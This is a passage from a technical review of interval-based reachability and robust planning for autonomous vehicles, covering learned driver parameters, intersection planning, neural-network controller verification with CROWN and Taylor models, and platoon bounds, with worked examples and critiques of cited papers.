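| Measurements | Gain | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 to 0.450 | 22.3 to 24.2 | 85.0 to 90.7 |
| 10 | 0.167 to 0.433 | 22.4 to 24.1 | 85.4 to 90.5 |
| 100 | 0.253 to 0.347 | 23.2 to 23.8 | 87.4 to 89.2 |
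| 1,000 | 0.284 to 0.316 | 23.4 to 23.6 | 88.0 to 88.6 |

The highway predictor can give exact bounds for this driver, so all of the width comes from the remaining uncertainty about the gain. Ten measurements hardly narrow the range of distances, while a hundred reduce it from 5.8 to 1.8 m. With 100 measurements, raising the confidence level by lowering $\delta$ from 5 to 0.5 per cent widens the interval for the gain by only about 14 per cent.

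In traffic, however, the driver closes the 5 m/s gap to the target speed. As the car approaches 25 m/s, its acceleration goes to zero whatever the gain is, so further measurements add almost no information about the gain. At ten measurements a second, the whole approach provides about as much information as 17 of the measurements in the example. The half-width then stays at about 0.11 until the driver speeds up or slows down again.

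Learning can also make a prediction wrong. Suppose the driver's true target speed is 24 m/s and the gain is 0.3. At 20 m/s the car accelerates at 1.2 m/s², which the planner attributes to a gain of 0.24 and a target of 25 m/s. After 1,000 such measurements, the planner predicts that the car's speed 4 seconds later will be between 22.96 and 23.21 m/s. The true speed will be 22.80 m/s, which is outside this range but inside the one computed before learning. The wrong target speed causes a constant bias, which averaging cannot remove.

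### Enclosing the ellipsoid

The highway predictor needs a polytope of matrices, so the planner must enclose the ellipsoid in a shape with corners. For simplicity, Leurent and colleagues use a cube with $2^d$ corners. They give its half-width as $\sqrt{\beta_N/\lambda_{\max}(G_N)}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

This cube is generally too small. The ellipsoid extends $\beta_N/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ from its centre along the axis with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, so its longest half-axis corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue. A cube needs a half-width of $\beta_N/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(G_N)}$ to be certain to enclose the ellipsoid. The paper's appendix uses the smallest eigenvalue to bound the estimation error. Leurent's thesis repeats the formula with the largest eigenvalue, although it describes putting a sphere around the ellipsoid and then a cube around the sphere, which would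 require the smallest.

For example, with $\beta_N=3$ and eigenvalues of 100 and 10,000, the half-axes are 0.3 and 0.03. The printed formula gives a half-width of 0.017, which is too small in both directions. If the simulations used this formula, the planner's parameter sets did not have the stated confidence.

A driver with no slower leader and enough room ahead never uses the two braking gains, so the measurements contain no information about them. The smallest eigenvalue then stays at $\lambda$, and the corrected cube has a half-width of at least $\sqrt d\,S$ for every gain, including those the data determine well. This is no better than the limit $S$ known from the start.

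The appendices of the paper and the thesis describe a tighter polytope, a box aligned with the ellipsoid's axes that uses each axis's own eigenvalue. Its corners should be

$$\theta_N+\beta_N\,P\Lambda^{-1/2}h,\qquad h\in\{-1,1\}^d,$$

where the columns of $P$ are the unit eigenvectors of $G_N$ and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalues. (Both appendices print $P^{-1}$ instead of $P$, which in general tilts the box the wrong way.) A program should also discard any part of the box that lies outside the original gain ranges. For a driver who has not yet braked, this leaves the full original range for the braking gains and a narrow one for the others.

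### Searching over manoeuvres

At the intersection the ego vehicle follows a fixed path and chooses between three actions: faster, constant speed and slower. Leurent and colleagues search for a sequence of actions with an algorithm that Hren and Munos published in 2008. It builds a tree of plans and gives each plan $a$ of length $h$ an upper bound on the score it could still reach:

$$U(a)=\sum_{n=0}^{h-1}\gamma^n\underline R_n(a)+\frac{\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}.$$

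Here $\underline R_n$ is the lowest reward in the predicted box at step $n$. The last term uses the highest possible reward, 1, for every later step. The algorithm picks the plan with the highest bound, extends it by each possible action, and repeats until its budget is used up.

With $\gamma=0.9$, a first action that might cause a collision has a bound of $0+9=9$, while slowing down safely has a bound of $0.5+9=9.5$. The algorithm therefore extends the plan that begins with slowing down first. The simulations allowed 100 extensions. An exhaustive search with this budget would cover all four-step plans and about three quarters of the five-step plans, whereas the algorithm can look further ahead by skipping poor plans.

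Leurent and colleagues also bound the gap between the best possible return and the pessimistic return of the chosen plan. The bound has a constant term for disturbances, a term for the limited search, and a term for the estimation error. Leurent and colleagues state that the last term shrinks like $\ln N/N$ if the measurements keep providing information about every gain.

This rate appears to be too fast. In the table above, ten times as many measurements make the band of speeds only about three times narrower, and a reward that varies smoothly with speed would lose value in proportion to the band's width. The proof limits the width of the boxes to a multiple of the disturbance's range, so without disturbances the boxes would have zero width. The example has no disturbance, yet its speed band is still 0.6 m/s wide after 100 measurements. The mistake doesn't affect the proof that the pessimistic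 return is a lower bound, because that proof doesn't use this step.

### Unknown routes

A car approaching an intersection may turn left, turn right or go straight on. The driver model measures deviations from the centre of the driver's lane, so the planner must assume a route before it can write down the linear equations. Leurent and colleagues use one model for each possible route of each observed vehicle.

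A single interval for all routes would be much too wide. Suppose that in 3 seconds a car will be 8 to 12 m further forward, and either 13 to 17 m to the left if it turns left or 13 to 17 m to the right if it turns right. Each route gives a box of 4 by 4 m. The smallest box around both is 34 m wide and includes the 26 m between them, where the car would not be on either route. The heading interval would run from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, which includes straight ahead, so the next prediction step would also include the car driving forward out of the intersection. Using a separate model for each route keeps the space between the two boxes out of the prediction.

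For each route's model, the planner computes all values that the next measurement could take, given the remaining gains and the noise, and drops the route if the actual measurement is not among them. With several state variables, this check is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

Suppose a left turn requires a turning rate between 0.4 and 0.8 rad/s, going straight requires one between −0.1 and 0.1 rad/s, and the measurement error is at most 0.1 rad/s. A measured rate of 0.5 rad/s then rules out the straight route. Before the turn begins, both routes produce the same motion, so the planner has to keep both. A measured rate of 0.25 rad/s, which might occur if the driver pulls into a driveway, would rule out both routes, and the planner would need a fallback prediction.

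This test requires bounded noise, but the simulations used normally distributed measurement noise, which is unbounded. The planner may therefore occasionally reject the true route, and a designer would have to account for this risk in addition to $\delta$.

To plan with the remaining models, Leurent and colleagues look for

$$\max_a\ \min_m\ \sum_n\gamma^n R_n^m(a),$$

where $R_n^m(a)$ is the reward at step $n$ if the ego vehicle follows plan $a$ and model $m$ is correct. The minimum has to apply to complete plans. Suppose that, after entering the intersection, the ego vehicle must hurry if the other car turns left and stop if it goes straight on. The correct choice gives a return of 2 and the wrong one 0, while waiting at the entrance always gives 1. If the planner solved each case separately, entering would appear to be worth 2 in both. But no single plan that starts with entering works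 in both cases, so the planner should wait.

Waiting may still be overcautious, because the ego vehicle might see which way the other car is going before it has to hurry or stop. The formula requires a complete plan in advance and does not account for what the vehicle might observe later.

### Three sources of slack

The pessimistic return can be lower than the true worst-case return for the same three reasons as in the roundabout planner. According to Leurent and colleagues, the boxes include unreachable states, the predictor allows gains to change even though they are constant, and the worst case is taken separately at every step.

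Bounds can become much wider if they allow a driver's constant gain to vary over time. Suppose the target speed is 25 m/s for 4 seconds and then 20 m/s for another 4 seconds. A driver who starts at 20 m/s with a constant gain between 0.15 and 0.45 ends up between 20.69 and 21.25 m/s, because a driver who speeds up quickly also slows down quickly. If the gain can change, the driver may speed up with a gain of 0.45 and slow down with a gain of 0.15. The range becomes 20.37 to 22.29 m/s, more than three times as wide. With the gain interval learned from 100 measurements, the extra width falls from 1.36 to 0.35 m/s, so learning reduces this overestimate as well as the true uncertainty.

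The method for routes adds up the rewards along each route before taking the minimum over the routes, so its worst case cannot have a car turn left in the first second and right in the next. Within each route, the planner still uses a separate worst state from the box at every step.

A worst-case score also ignores how likely each outcome is. As Leurent points out, if every manoeuvre could end in a collision, the planner does not favour the one where a collision is least likely.

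### The obstacle and intersection experiments

Leurent and colleagues tested the planner on two simulated tasks, with 100 random seeds each. In the first, an object must reach a goal without hitting obstacles while moving through a medium with unknown friction that differs between the two directions of motion. The second is the intersection in highway-env.

They compared the robust planner with an oracle given the true parameters and with nominal planners that treat the estimated gains as exact. At the intersection, one nominal planner was given the other cars' routes, and another estimated them by choosing the model with the smallest prediction error. They also compared the robust planner with a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by trial and error to score actions.

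| Task | Planner | Collisions | Lowest return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Oracle | 0% | 11.6 | 14.2 ± 1.3 |
| Obstacles | Nominal | 4% | 2.8 | 13.8 ± 2.0 |
| Obstacles | Robust | 0% | 10.4 | 13.0 ± 1.5 |
| Obstacles | Deep Q-network | 6% | 1.7 | 12.3 ± 2.5 |
| Intersection | Oracle | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 ± 0.5 |
| Intersection | Nominal, told the routes | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 ± 1.5 |
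| Intersection | Nominal, guessing the routes | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 ± 0.3 |
| Intersection | Robust | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 ± 0.3 |
| Intersection | Deep Q-network | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 ± 0.6 |

The network achieved its results after 3,000 training episodes, during which it collided about 900 times in the obstacle task and 1,060 times at the intersection.

With no collisions in 100 independent runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. At the intersection, the difference between 0 and 4 collisions could also be luck. If both planners were equally safe, the nominal planner would have all four collisions about 6 per cent of the time, and all eight collisions across both tasks only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The difference between 0 and 33 is far too large to be luck, so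 keeping every plausible route open prevented collisions in this simulator.

In the obstacle task, the robust planner's mean return was 6 per cent lower than the nominal planner's, a difference of about three standard errors. At the intersection, it was 3 per cent lower than that of the nominal planner that was told the routes, which is only 1.3 standard errors with the printed standard deviations. But the standard deviation of 0.3 for the nominal planner that had to guess the routes is suspiciously small, since that planner's worst episode alone would account for 0.29. If the paper has swapped the two nominal planners' standard deviations, the 3 per cent loss is nearly five standard errors and almost certainly real. The robust planner was safer than the planner that guessed, and its mean return was 11 per cent higher.

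The appendix gives $\delta=0.9$ for both experiments. Taken literally, this guarantees only a 10 per cent probability that the parameter set contains the true gains. The intended confidence level may have been 90 per cent. In either case, the absence of collisions does not show that the sets reached their stated confidence, because a plan can be safe even when the true gains lie outside the set.

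### Hard noise limits and learned control sets

Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Interval Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, replace the statistical assumption about the noise with a hard limit on its size. They also assume that the motion keeps providing information about every parameter. The parameter set then contains the true values with certainty, and the controller intersects each new set with the earlier ones so that the estimated set never grows. They use the controller to keep a car in its lane.

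In the example with one gain, if the acceleration error had a hard limit of 0.5 m/s², a single measurement would determine the gain to within 0.1. The statistical method needs about 20 measurements for the same half-width. However, the error could be the same every time without exceeding the hard limit, and further measurements would then not narrow the set of possible gains.

Both methods depend on the formula for the driver. The methods in two papers from 2025 instead learn which accelerations a driver uses. Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues fit their zonotope around the last five estimates, covering about one second, of a car's acceleration and path curvature, and add a safety margin that the designer has to tune.

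Such a set describes what the driver has done recently, which can be very different from what the driver will do next. If a steady driver's set allows accelerations between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², the predicted positions after 2 seconds extend 1 m to either side of the constant-speed position. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² will be 8 m behind that position. A planner that learns gains can handle this case better. It keeps the full original range for a braking gain it has not yet observed, so it can predict hard braking by a driver who has never had to brake.

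Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, enclose the observed accelerations in an ellipse and enlarge it whenever a new one falls outside. The prediction made before the enlargement did not cover that acceleration. To cover the worst case from the start, they require the initial data to include the most extreme accelerations the vehicle can produce. But their update rule never shrinks the ellipse, so with this initial data the predictions would stay as wide as they would be without learning.

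## A vehicle steered by a neural network

A neural network that steers a car has no unknown gains, but even the small network in the bicycle-model experiment below has about 10,800 weights and biases. A predictor must bound the network's output and also track how that output depends on the state, because this dependence keeps the car on course.

### Passing a box through the layers

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a simple function to every entry. The most common choice is the ReLU, $\max(z,0)$, and each entry is called a neuron. With the positive and negative parts defined as before, interval arithmetic bounds the first step by

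$$\underline z=W^+\underline x-W^-\overline x+b,\qquad \overline z=W^+\overline x-W^-\underline x+b .$$

The ReLU never decreases, so the program applies it to both ends. The result is the input box for the next layer.

Take a controller whose input $x$ is the car's distance from the lane centre, between −1 and 1 m. It has two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(x,0),\qquad h_2=\max(-x,0),\qquad u=-0.5\,h_1+0.5\,h_2 .$$

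The output is $-0.5x$ for every $x$. Interval arithmetic bounds both neurons between 0 and 1 and the output between −0.5 and 0.5, which is the exact output range.

If the last layer computed $h_1+h_2$ instead, the network would return $|x|$, which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 2 because it treats the two neurons as independent, although only one can be positive at a time. This is the dependency effect again, and in a deep network every layer can add to it.

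### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $\underline z<0$ and $\overline z>0$, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \max(z,0)\ \le\ \frac{\overline z\,(z-\underline z)}{\overline z-\underline z}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\in[0,1].$$

If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line there and the program uses it unchanged.

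The program then works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight, and substitutes the formula for the layer before. It repeats this until only the network's input is left:

$$\underline C x+\underline d\ \le\ N(x)\ \le\ \overline C x+\overline d\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ in the box.}$$

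The lines depend on bounds for each neuron's input. The program can compute these bounds by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron.

For $|x|$ this gives the exact range, because the two upper lines, $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$, add up to 1, and the two lower lines, $\alpha x$ and $-\alpha x$, add up to 0.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Bounding the inputs of all the neurons takes longer. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that the total computation grows as $k^2M^3$ for $k$ layers with $M$ neurons each. Doubling the width of the layers therefore multiplies the computation by eight.

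If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe splits the input box and bounds the pieces separately, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. It usually splits along the variable whose slope times interval width is largest. Smaller boxes allow tighter lines and leave more neurons with inputs that stay on one side of zero. In the two-neuron example, a single split at $x=0$ makes both neurons linear and the bounds exact. The verifier also searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, so it can return "falsified" as well as "verified", or "unknown" if it runs out of time.

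### The lost feedback

Suppose the controller's output moves the car sideways by $u$ metres in one step, so that its new position is $x+u$. Since $u=-0.5x$, the new position is $0.5x$ and lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m. A program that bounds the network first and the vehicle afterwards gets

$$[-1,1]+[-0.5,0.5]=[-1.5,\,1.5].$$

The bounds on the network were exact, so a better network verifier would not narrow the interval. The upper bound of 1.5 m combines a car 1 m to the left with a steering command that the network gives only to a car 1 m to the right. If the program repeats the calculation, the interval grows by half at every step. After ten steps it reaches ±58 m, while the car is within 1 mm of the lane centre.

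Jafarpour and colleagues describe this approach as treating the controller as an adversary. Linear bounds avoid much of the problem because they still contain $x$. In the example they are

$$-(0.25+0.5\alpha)\,x-0.25\ \le\ u\ \le\ -(0.25+0.5\alpha)\,x+0.25 ,$$

and adding $x$ to all three parts lets the opposite effects cancel before the program inserts any numbers. How much of the cancellation survives depends on $\alpha$:

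| $\alpha$ | Bounds on the command $u$ | Bounds on the new position $x+u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The slope that gives the tightest bounds on the network gives the loosest bounds on the car, and vice versa. A program should therefore choose the slopes that give the tightest bounds on the quantity it must ultimately bound. Li and colleagues make this possible by writing the vehicle and the network as a single chain of operations and bounding the vehicle's next state directly.

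For a vehicle that moves continuously according to $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, the same idea gives

$$Ax+B\,N(x)\ \ge\ \big(A+B^+\underline C-B^-\overline C\big)\,x+B^+\underline d-B^-\overline d ,$$

with a corresponding upper bound. The matrix in brackets adds the vehicle's own response to each variable and the controller's response to it. The program then applies the face rule to this sum.

The face rule alone recovers only part of the feedback. Take a car at 10 m/s that moves in the direction $\psi+\beta$, as in the simulator's full bicycle model, so that for small angles $\dot y=10(\psi+\beta)$. The controller sets the slip angle to $\beta=-\psi-0.1y$. The lateral position is within 0.2 m of the lane centre and the heading within 0.05 rad of the lane's direction. The speed of the upper bound on $y$ depends on how the program handles $\beta$:

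- If it uses the range of $\beta$ over the whole box, the bound moves outwards at 1.2 m/s.
- If it uses the range of $\beta$ on the face $y=0.2$, the bound moves outwards at 0.8 m/s.
- If it inserts the formula for $\beta$, the heading cancels and the bound moves inwards at 0.2 m/s, as the real car does.

Jafarpour and colleagues call the second method interconnection-based and the third interaction-based. A real network would only approximate this controller, and the linear bounds would not be tight. If the upper linear bound were 0.01 rad too high, the position bound would still move inwards at 0.1 m/s.

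Most vehicle equations are nonlinear. For these, Jafarpour and colleagues bound the partial derivatives over the box and expand the equations around one of its corners. If that is the lowest corner, every variable in the box is at least as large as its value there, so each difference from the corner has a known sign, which determines the derivative bound to use.

The expansion's bounds can be tighter or wider than those of ordinary interval arithmetic. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1, its refined version gives the exact range of $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, which is −0.18 to 0.22, while ordinary interval arithmetic gives −0.22 to 0.22. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$, the refined version gives −0.08 to 0.08, while ordinary interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 0 to 0.04. Both results contain the exact range, so a program can compute both and keep their intersection.

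### An experiment with the bicycle model

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested their numpy toolbox on a car that a neural network steers and accelerates. The network has four inputs (the two position coordinates, the heading and the speed), two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, and two outputs. It imitates a slower controller that drives the car to the origin while avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 2 centred at (4, 4). The network outputs a new command every 0.25 seconds.

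The initial box was small, with both position coordinates between 7.95 and 8.05, the speed between 1.995 and 2.005, and the heading within 0.005 rad of −120 degrees. The program computed linear bounds on the network, evaluated them on each face of the box, and used those values in interval versions of the vehicle equations. It then followed the resulting box through 1.25 seconds of motion, or five decisions by the network. This took an average of 0.030 seconds over 100 runs, fast enough for a planner to repeat it many times a second.

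Harapanahalli and colleagues plot the predicted region with 100 simulated trajectories but do not report the region's width. The initial box is also far from the obstacle. With distances in metres, the obstacle's edge is at least 3.6 m away, and a car that kept its initial speed would travel 2.5 m within the horizon. To hit the obstacle in that time, the car would need an average acceleration of about 1.4 m/s² straight towards it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method's speed than for its tightness. The method also computes the bounds in Euler steps of 0.05 seconds without allowing for the truncation error, so a strict guarantee for continuous motion would need the correction from the section on the roundabout planner.

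### The cruise-control benchmark

ARCH, a yearly competition for verification tools, includes an adaptive cruise control among its standard problems. A neural network controls a car that follows another. It receives the follower's speed, the distance to the leader, the difference in speed, a set speed of 30 m/s and a desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, and it commands an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The leader starts 79 to 100 m ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s and brakes with a command of −2 m/s², while the follower starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Both cars' actual acceleration lags slightly behind the command. A tool has to prove that for 5 seconds the distance never falls below 10 m plus the distance the follower would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

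This property is relatively easy to prove because the follower would satisfy it even without braking. In the worst case, the leader covers about 139 m in 5 seconds. A follower that held 30.2 m/s would cover 151 m, leaving a distance of about 67 m, almost 15 m more than the 52.3 m required at that speed.

A tool with loose bounds can therefore also verify this benchmark, because it only has to show that the network's commands stay below about 0.9 m/s² and can ignore how they depend on the distance between the cars. A "verified" result here is weak evidence that a tool preserves the feedback between network and vehicle. If the cars started 15 m closer together, the proof would depend on the network's braking.

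### Taylor models

Linear bounds keep the link between the network's input and output within one step. If the program puts the result into an upright box before the next step, it loses the link again. A Taylor model carries it forward by representing a quantity as a polynomial in the initial uncertainties plus an interval for everything the polynomial leaves out:

$$p(z)+I,\qquad z\in[-1,1]^n .$$

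For a car travelling at 20 to 22 m/s, the speed is $21+z$. If its driver has a gain of 0.3 and a target of 25 m/s, a one-second Euler step gives

$$(21+z)+0.3\,\big(25-(21+z)\big)=22.2+0.7z ,$$

or 21.5 to 22.9 m/s. This is the exact result of the step, for which interval arithmetic gave 20.9 to 23.5 m/s. The program does not need to rewrite the formula by hand, because the two occurrences of the speed contain the same $z$ and combine automatically.

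The error interval bounds the terms that the polynomial leaves out. For example, air resistance grows with the square of the speed. If the speed is $21+z$, with $z$ between $-1$ and $1$, its square is $441+42z+z^2$. A linear Taylor model keeps $441+42z$ and replaces $z^2$ with the interval $[0,1]$. This gives a range of 399 to 484, while the true range is 400 to 484.

For continuous motion, the program inserts a candidate polynomial into the integral form of the equation of motion to get a better one. It then enlarges a trial error interval until the calculation maps the interval into itself, as validated integration does with boxes.

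Earlier tools combined Taylor models for the vehicle with CROWN for the network, but typically converted the Taylor model to a box before passing it to the network. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, avoid this conversion. They require CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the network's output is again a linear function plus an interval. The bounds on the two-neuron controller already have this form, with an error interval of ±0.25. Between decisions, the program treats the command as an extra, constant state variable, so the command stays linked to the state from which the network computed it.

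Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and, optionally, products of a linear term with time, so that the calculation suits a graphics processor. For $n$ state variables, the number of coefficients grows as $n^2$, instead of $n^3$ for a full quadratic polynomial. The drawback is that all other curvature goes into the error interval.

They compared the tool with two others over 128 random initial sets. For a learned vehicle model that moves in discrete steps, running CROWN over all ten steps at once gave slightly tighter bounds, but the new tool was about 100 times faster. For the equations of a quadrotor drone, immrax, the interval toolbox that runs the embedding system, was slightly faster than the new tool, but its bounds were much wider, and in up to 95 per cent of cases they grew until the numbers overflowed. The second comparison involves no neural network, so it shows the advantage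 of Taylor models over boxes for the vehicle's equations. Neither comparison isolates the benefit of removing the conversion between vehicle and network.

In one test, splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the bounds from 91.9 to 27.6, while the computing time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

The bounds still widen sharply over long horizons. When a neural controller flew the quadrotor, the median volume of the predicted set was 1.9 times that of densely sampled trajectories at the basic horizon. When the horizon was five times as long, the ratio was 18.6. These medians exclude cases with infinite bounds, which made up 42 per cent. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles into eight pieces in total reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24 per cent. Shen and Chou tested drones and a robot arm that pushes objects, so the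 figures may not apply to cars, which have simpler equations but more crowded surroundings.

### What such a proof covers

A proof applies only to the exact network weights and the vehicle model that the program analysed, so it no longer holds once the network is retrained. The experiments so far also assume that the network receives the true state.

Sometimes the vehicle model is a neural network. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) train a small network to reproduce a bicycle model at 6 m/s. They look for all states from which some permitted steering can keep a 2 m wide car inside a 3.5 m wide lane indefinitely. Their program divides the state space into boxes and labels each one certified, outside or undetermined. The undetermined part shrinks as the boxes become smaller. With steering angles of up to 5 degrees,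 computing the certified part took 0.35 seconds on the coarsest setting and 3.8 seconds on the finest, where the boxes are about 1.5 mm wide.

The certificate applies to the learned model. On test data, that model's root-mean-square difference from the bicycle equations is about 0.7 mm, but this average does not bound the largest error. Extending the certificate to the bicycle equations would require a guaranteed bound on the difference, added to the network's output as a disturbance.

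Measurement errors can be handled similarly. In the one-dimensional example, if the measured position has an error $e$ of up to 0.1 m, the controller computes $u=-0.5(x+e)$ and the new position is $0.5x$ plus or minus 0.05 m. The car no longer converges to the lane centre, but it ends up within 0.1 m of it. With a real network, the linear bounds must hold over a box enlarged by the measurement error.

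In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft starts on the centreline and must stay within 10 m of it for 20 seconds.

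Lin and colleagues work backwards from the states outside the runway instead of moving a box forward. For each state on a grid, they compute how close to failure the worst possible errors could bring the aircraft. They measured the errors on simulated test images and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway as long as no error exceeds a bound that covers 99.68 per cent of those measured. With a bound covering 99.7 per cent, the proof failed for the original controller but still succeeded for the same formula with other gains.

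The 99.68 per cent is the share of test images for which the error stayed within the bound, not a probability of safety. If the aircraft processed ten images a second and the errors were independent, there would be a 47 per cent chance of at least one error beyond the bound in 20 seconds. One such error would not necessarily cause an accident, because the proof assumes the most harmful errors within the bound at every moment, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

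In a second study, a neural network steers a rover around obstacles using uncertain position estimates. Lin and colleagues first tested the slower controller that this network imitates. They simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state, but the simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool configured to enclose each set in a box after every step. For a simplified rover with errors of up to 0.5 m in each position coordinate and 0.1 rad in heading, NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. They attribute the growing difference to the wrapping effect, which their method avoids. However, their method needs a grid over all state variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables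 require a million grid points, and two such vehicles would require $10^{12}$.

### Training a controller for tighter bounds

Designers who train the network themselves can also make it easier to verify. Shen and Chou include a penalty in the training objective that grows with the total width of the predicted boxes. Because their whole calculation is differentiable, the training algorithm can compute how each weight affects the width. They begin with short predictions and gradually lengthen them, because an untrained network's bounds can be so wide that training becomes unstable.

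The penalty alone would favour a controller that always gives the same command, because its output has no uncertainty. The objective therefore also includes a term for the controller's performance. In tests with 1,000 random initial sets, the trained networks performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much tighter bounds. Part of the tightening comes from a real change in behaviour, because a network that reacts less erratically to small differences also has a smaller true reachable set.

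Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train a neural network controller to keep the vehicle in a chosen set forever. If the set is a box, a single evaluation of the embedding system is enough to check this. If no lower bound is falling and no upper bound is rising, no trajectory that starts in the box can leave it.

An upright box often cannot have this property. Let $p$ be a position error and $v$ its rate of change. At the corner where both equal 1, the position error is growing whatever the controller does, so the state leaves the box. Adding the condition $|p+v|\le1$ cuts off this corner. With the command $\dot v=-2p-3v$, the remaining six-sided region works:

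- Where $p=1$, the new condition forces $v\le0$, so $p$ cannot grow.
- Where $v=1$, it forces $p\le0$, and $\dot v$ is at most $2-3=-1$.
- Where $p+v=1$, the sum changes at a rate of $-2(p+v)=-2$.

The opposite sides follow by symmetry. In general, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat each such combination of variables as an extra variable $y_i$ with its own lower and upper bound, and train with the objective

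$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda\sum_i\Big(\max\big(\varepsilon-\dot{\underline y}_i,\,0\big)+\max\big(\varepsilon+\dot{\overline y}_i,\,0\big)\Big).$$

The sum is zero only if every lower bound rises and every upper bound falls, each at a rate of at least the small number $\varepsilon$. The program checks the exact condition after every training step and stops once it holds.

Harapanahalli and Coogan tested their method on a segway with three state variables and an uncertainty of 2 per cent in each of its 11 model parameters. After 139 seconds of setup, training took 11.4 seconds, while an earlier method, FI-ODE, needed 2,758 seconds. However, the certified region had only about one hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's, which is equivalent to being roughly 4.7 times narrower in each of the three dimensions. They suspect the region is smaller because their method keeps its shape fixed during training,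 while FI-ODE can adjust it.

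## Tighter intervals for a platoon and for online planning

Harapanahalli and Coogan use the sum of position and velocity to describe a region that a vehicle never leaves. Gould and colleagues also use this sum to tighten predictions for a platoon, a row of vehicles in which each one follows the vehicle ahead. Their boxes are narrow enough to prove that the whole platoon will clear an obstacle, whereas boxes computed without the sum are too wide.

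### The platoon

Each vehicle is a point in the plane with position $p$ and velocity $v$. The leader follows a command $u(t)$ that an optimiser has computed in advance, and the followers react to the vehicle ahead:

$$\dot v^1=u(t)+w^1,\qquad \dot v^i=5\Big(p^{i-1}-p^i-0.5\,\frac{v^{i-1}}{\|v^{i-1}\|}\Big)+5\,(v^{i-1}-v^i)+w^i .$$

Each follower aims for a point 0.5 m behind the vehicle ahead and tries to match its velocity. The leader starts at (8, 7) m, moving at 2 m/s, and its command steers it around an obstacle to the origin. The optimiser enlarges the obstacle by 30 per cent for safety. The followers start 0.4 m apart at the same velocity. Every vehicle has an unknown disturbance $w$ of up to 0.01 m/s² in each direction. The program must bound all positions for three seconds.

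This is very little uncertainty. The accelerations here span 0.02 m/s², compared with 3.2 m/s² for the permitted drivers in the earlier braking example.

Suppose the platoon drives in a straight line. After 3 seconds, the disturbance can move the leader at most $0.01\cdot3^2/2$ m, or 4.5 cm, from its undisturbed position. The range for the second vehicle is also ±4.5 cm, and for the sixth it is about ±5 cm. The face rule instead gives ±18 cm for the second vehicle and ±2.1 m for the sixth. The excess comes from combining positions and speeds that never occur together, and the excess for each vehicle also widens the range for the one behind it.

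A box also loses the relation between neighbouring vehicles. The follower copies most of the leader's deviation, so the gap between the first two vehicles stays within 4 mm of its undisturbed value. Subtracting their exact position intervals bounds the gap's deviation only to ±9 cm.

### Lifting and refinement

If the rear car is between 0 and 2 m along the road and the front car is between 10 and 12 m, subtracting the intervals gives a gap of 8 to 12 m. A distance sensor, or a separate prediction of the gap, might put it between 9.5 and 10.5 m. Lifting adds a quantity like this gap to the state as an extra variable with its own bounds. The variable is redundant because the two positions determine it, but its interval can exclude combinations of positions that the original box allows.

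Refinement uses the relation between the variables to cut the box. If the gap were at least 11 m, the rear car could be at 1 m at most and the front car at 11 m at least, which halves both intervals. A gap of 9.5 to 10.5 m does not shrink the box, but it narrows some of its faces. When the program moves the rear car's lower bound, it holds that car at 0 m. The front car must then be between 10 and 10.5 m, so the program no longer has to allow for the rear driver seeing a gap of 12 m.

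In general, the program collects the original and extra variables in a vector $y=Hx$ and looks for numbers $a_k$ such that $\sum_k a_ky_k=0$ for every possible state. Each such relation gives another interval for every variable that appears in it:

$$y_j\in-\frac{1}{a_j}\sum_{k\ne j}a_k\,[\underline y_k,\overline y_k].$$

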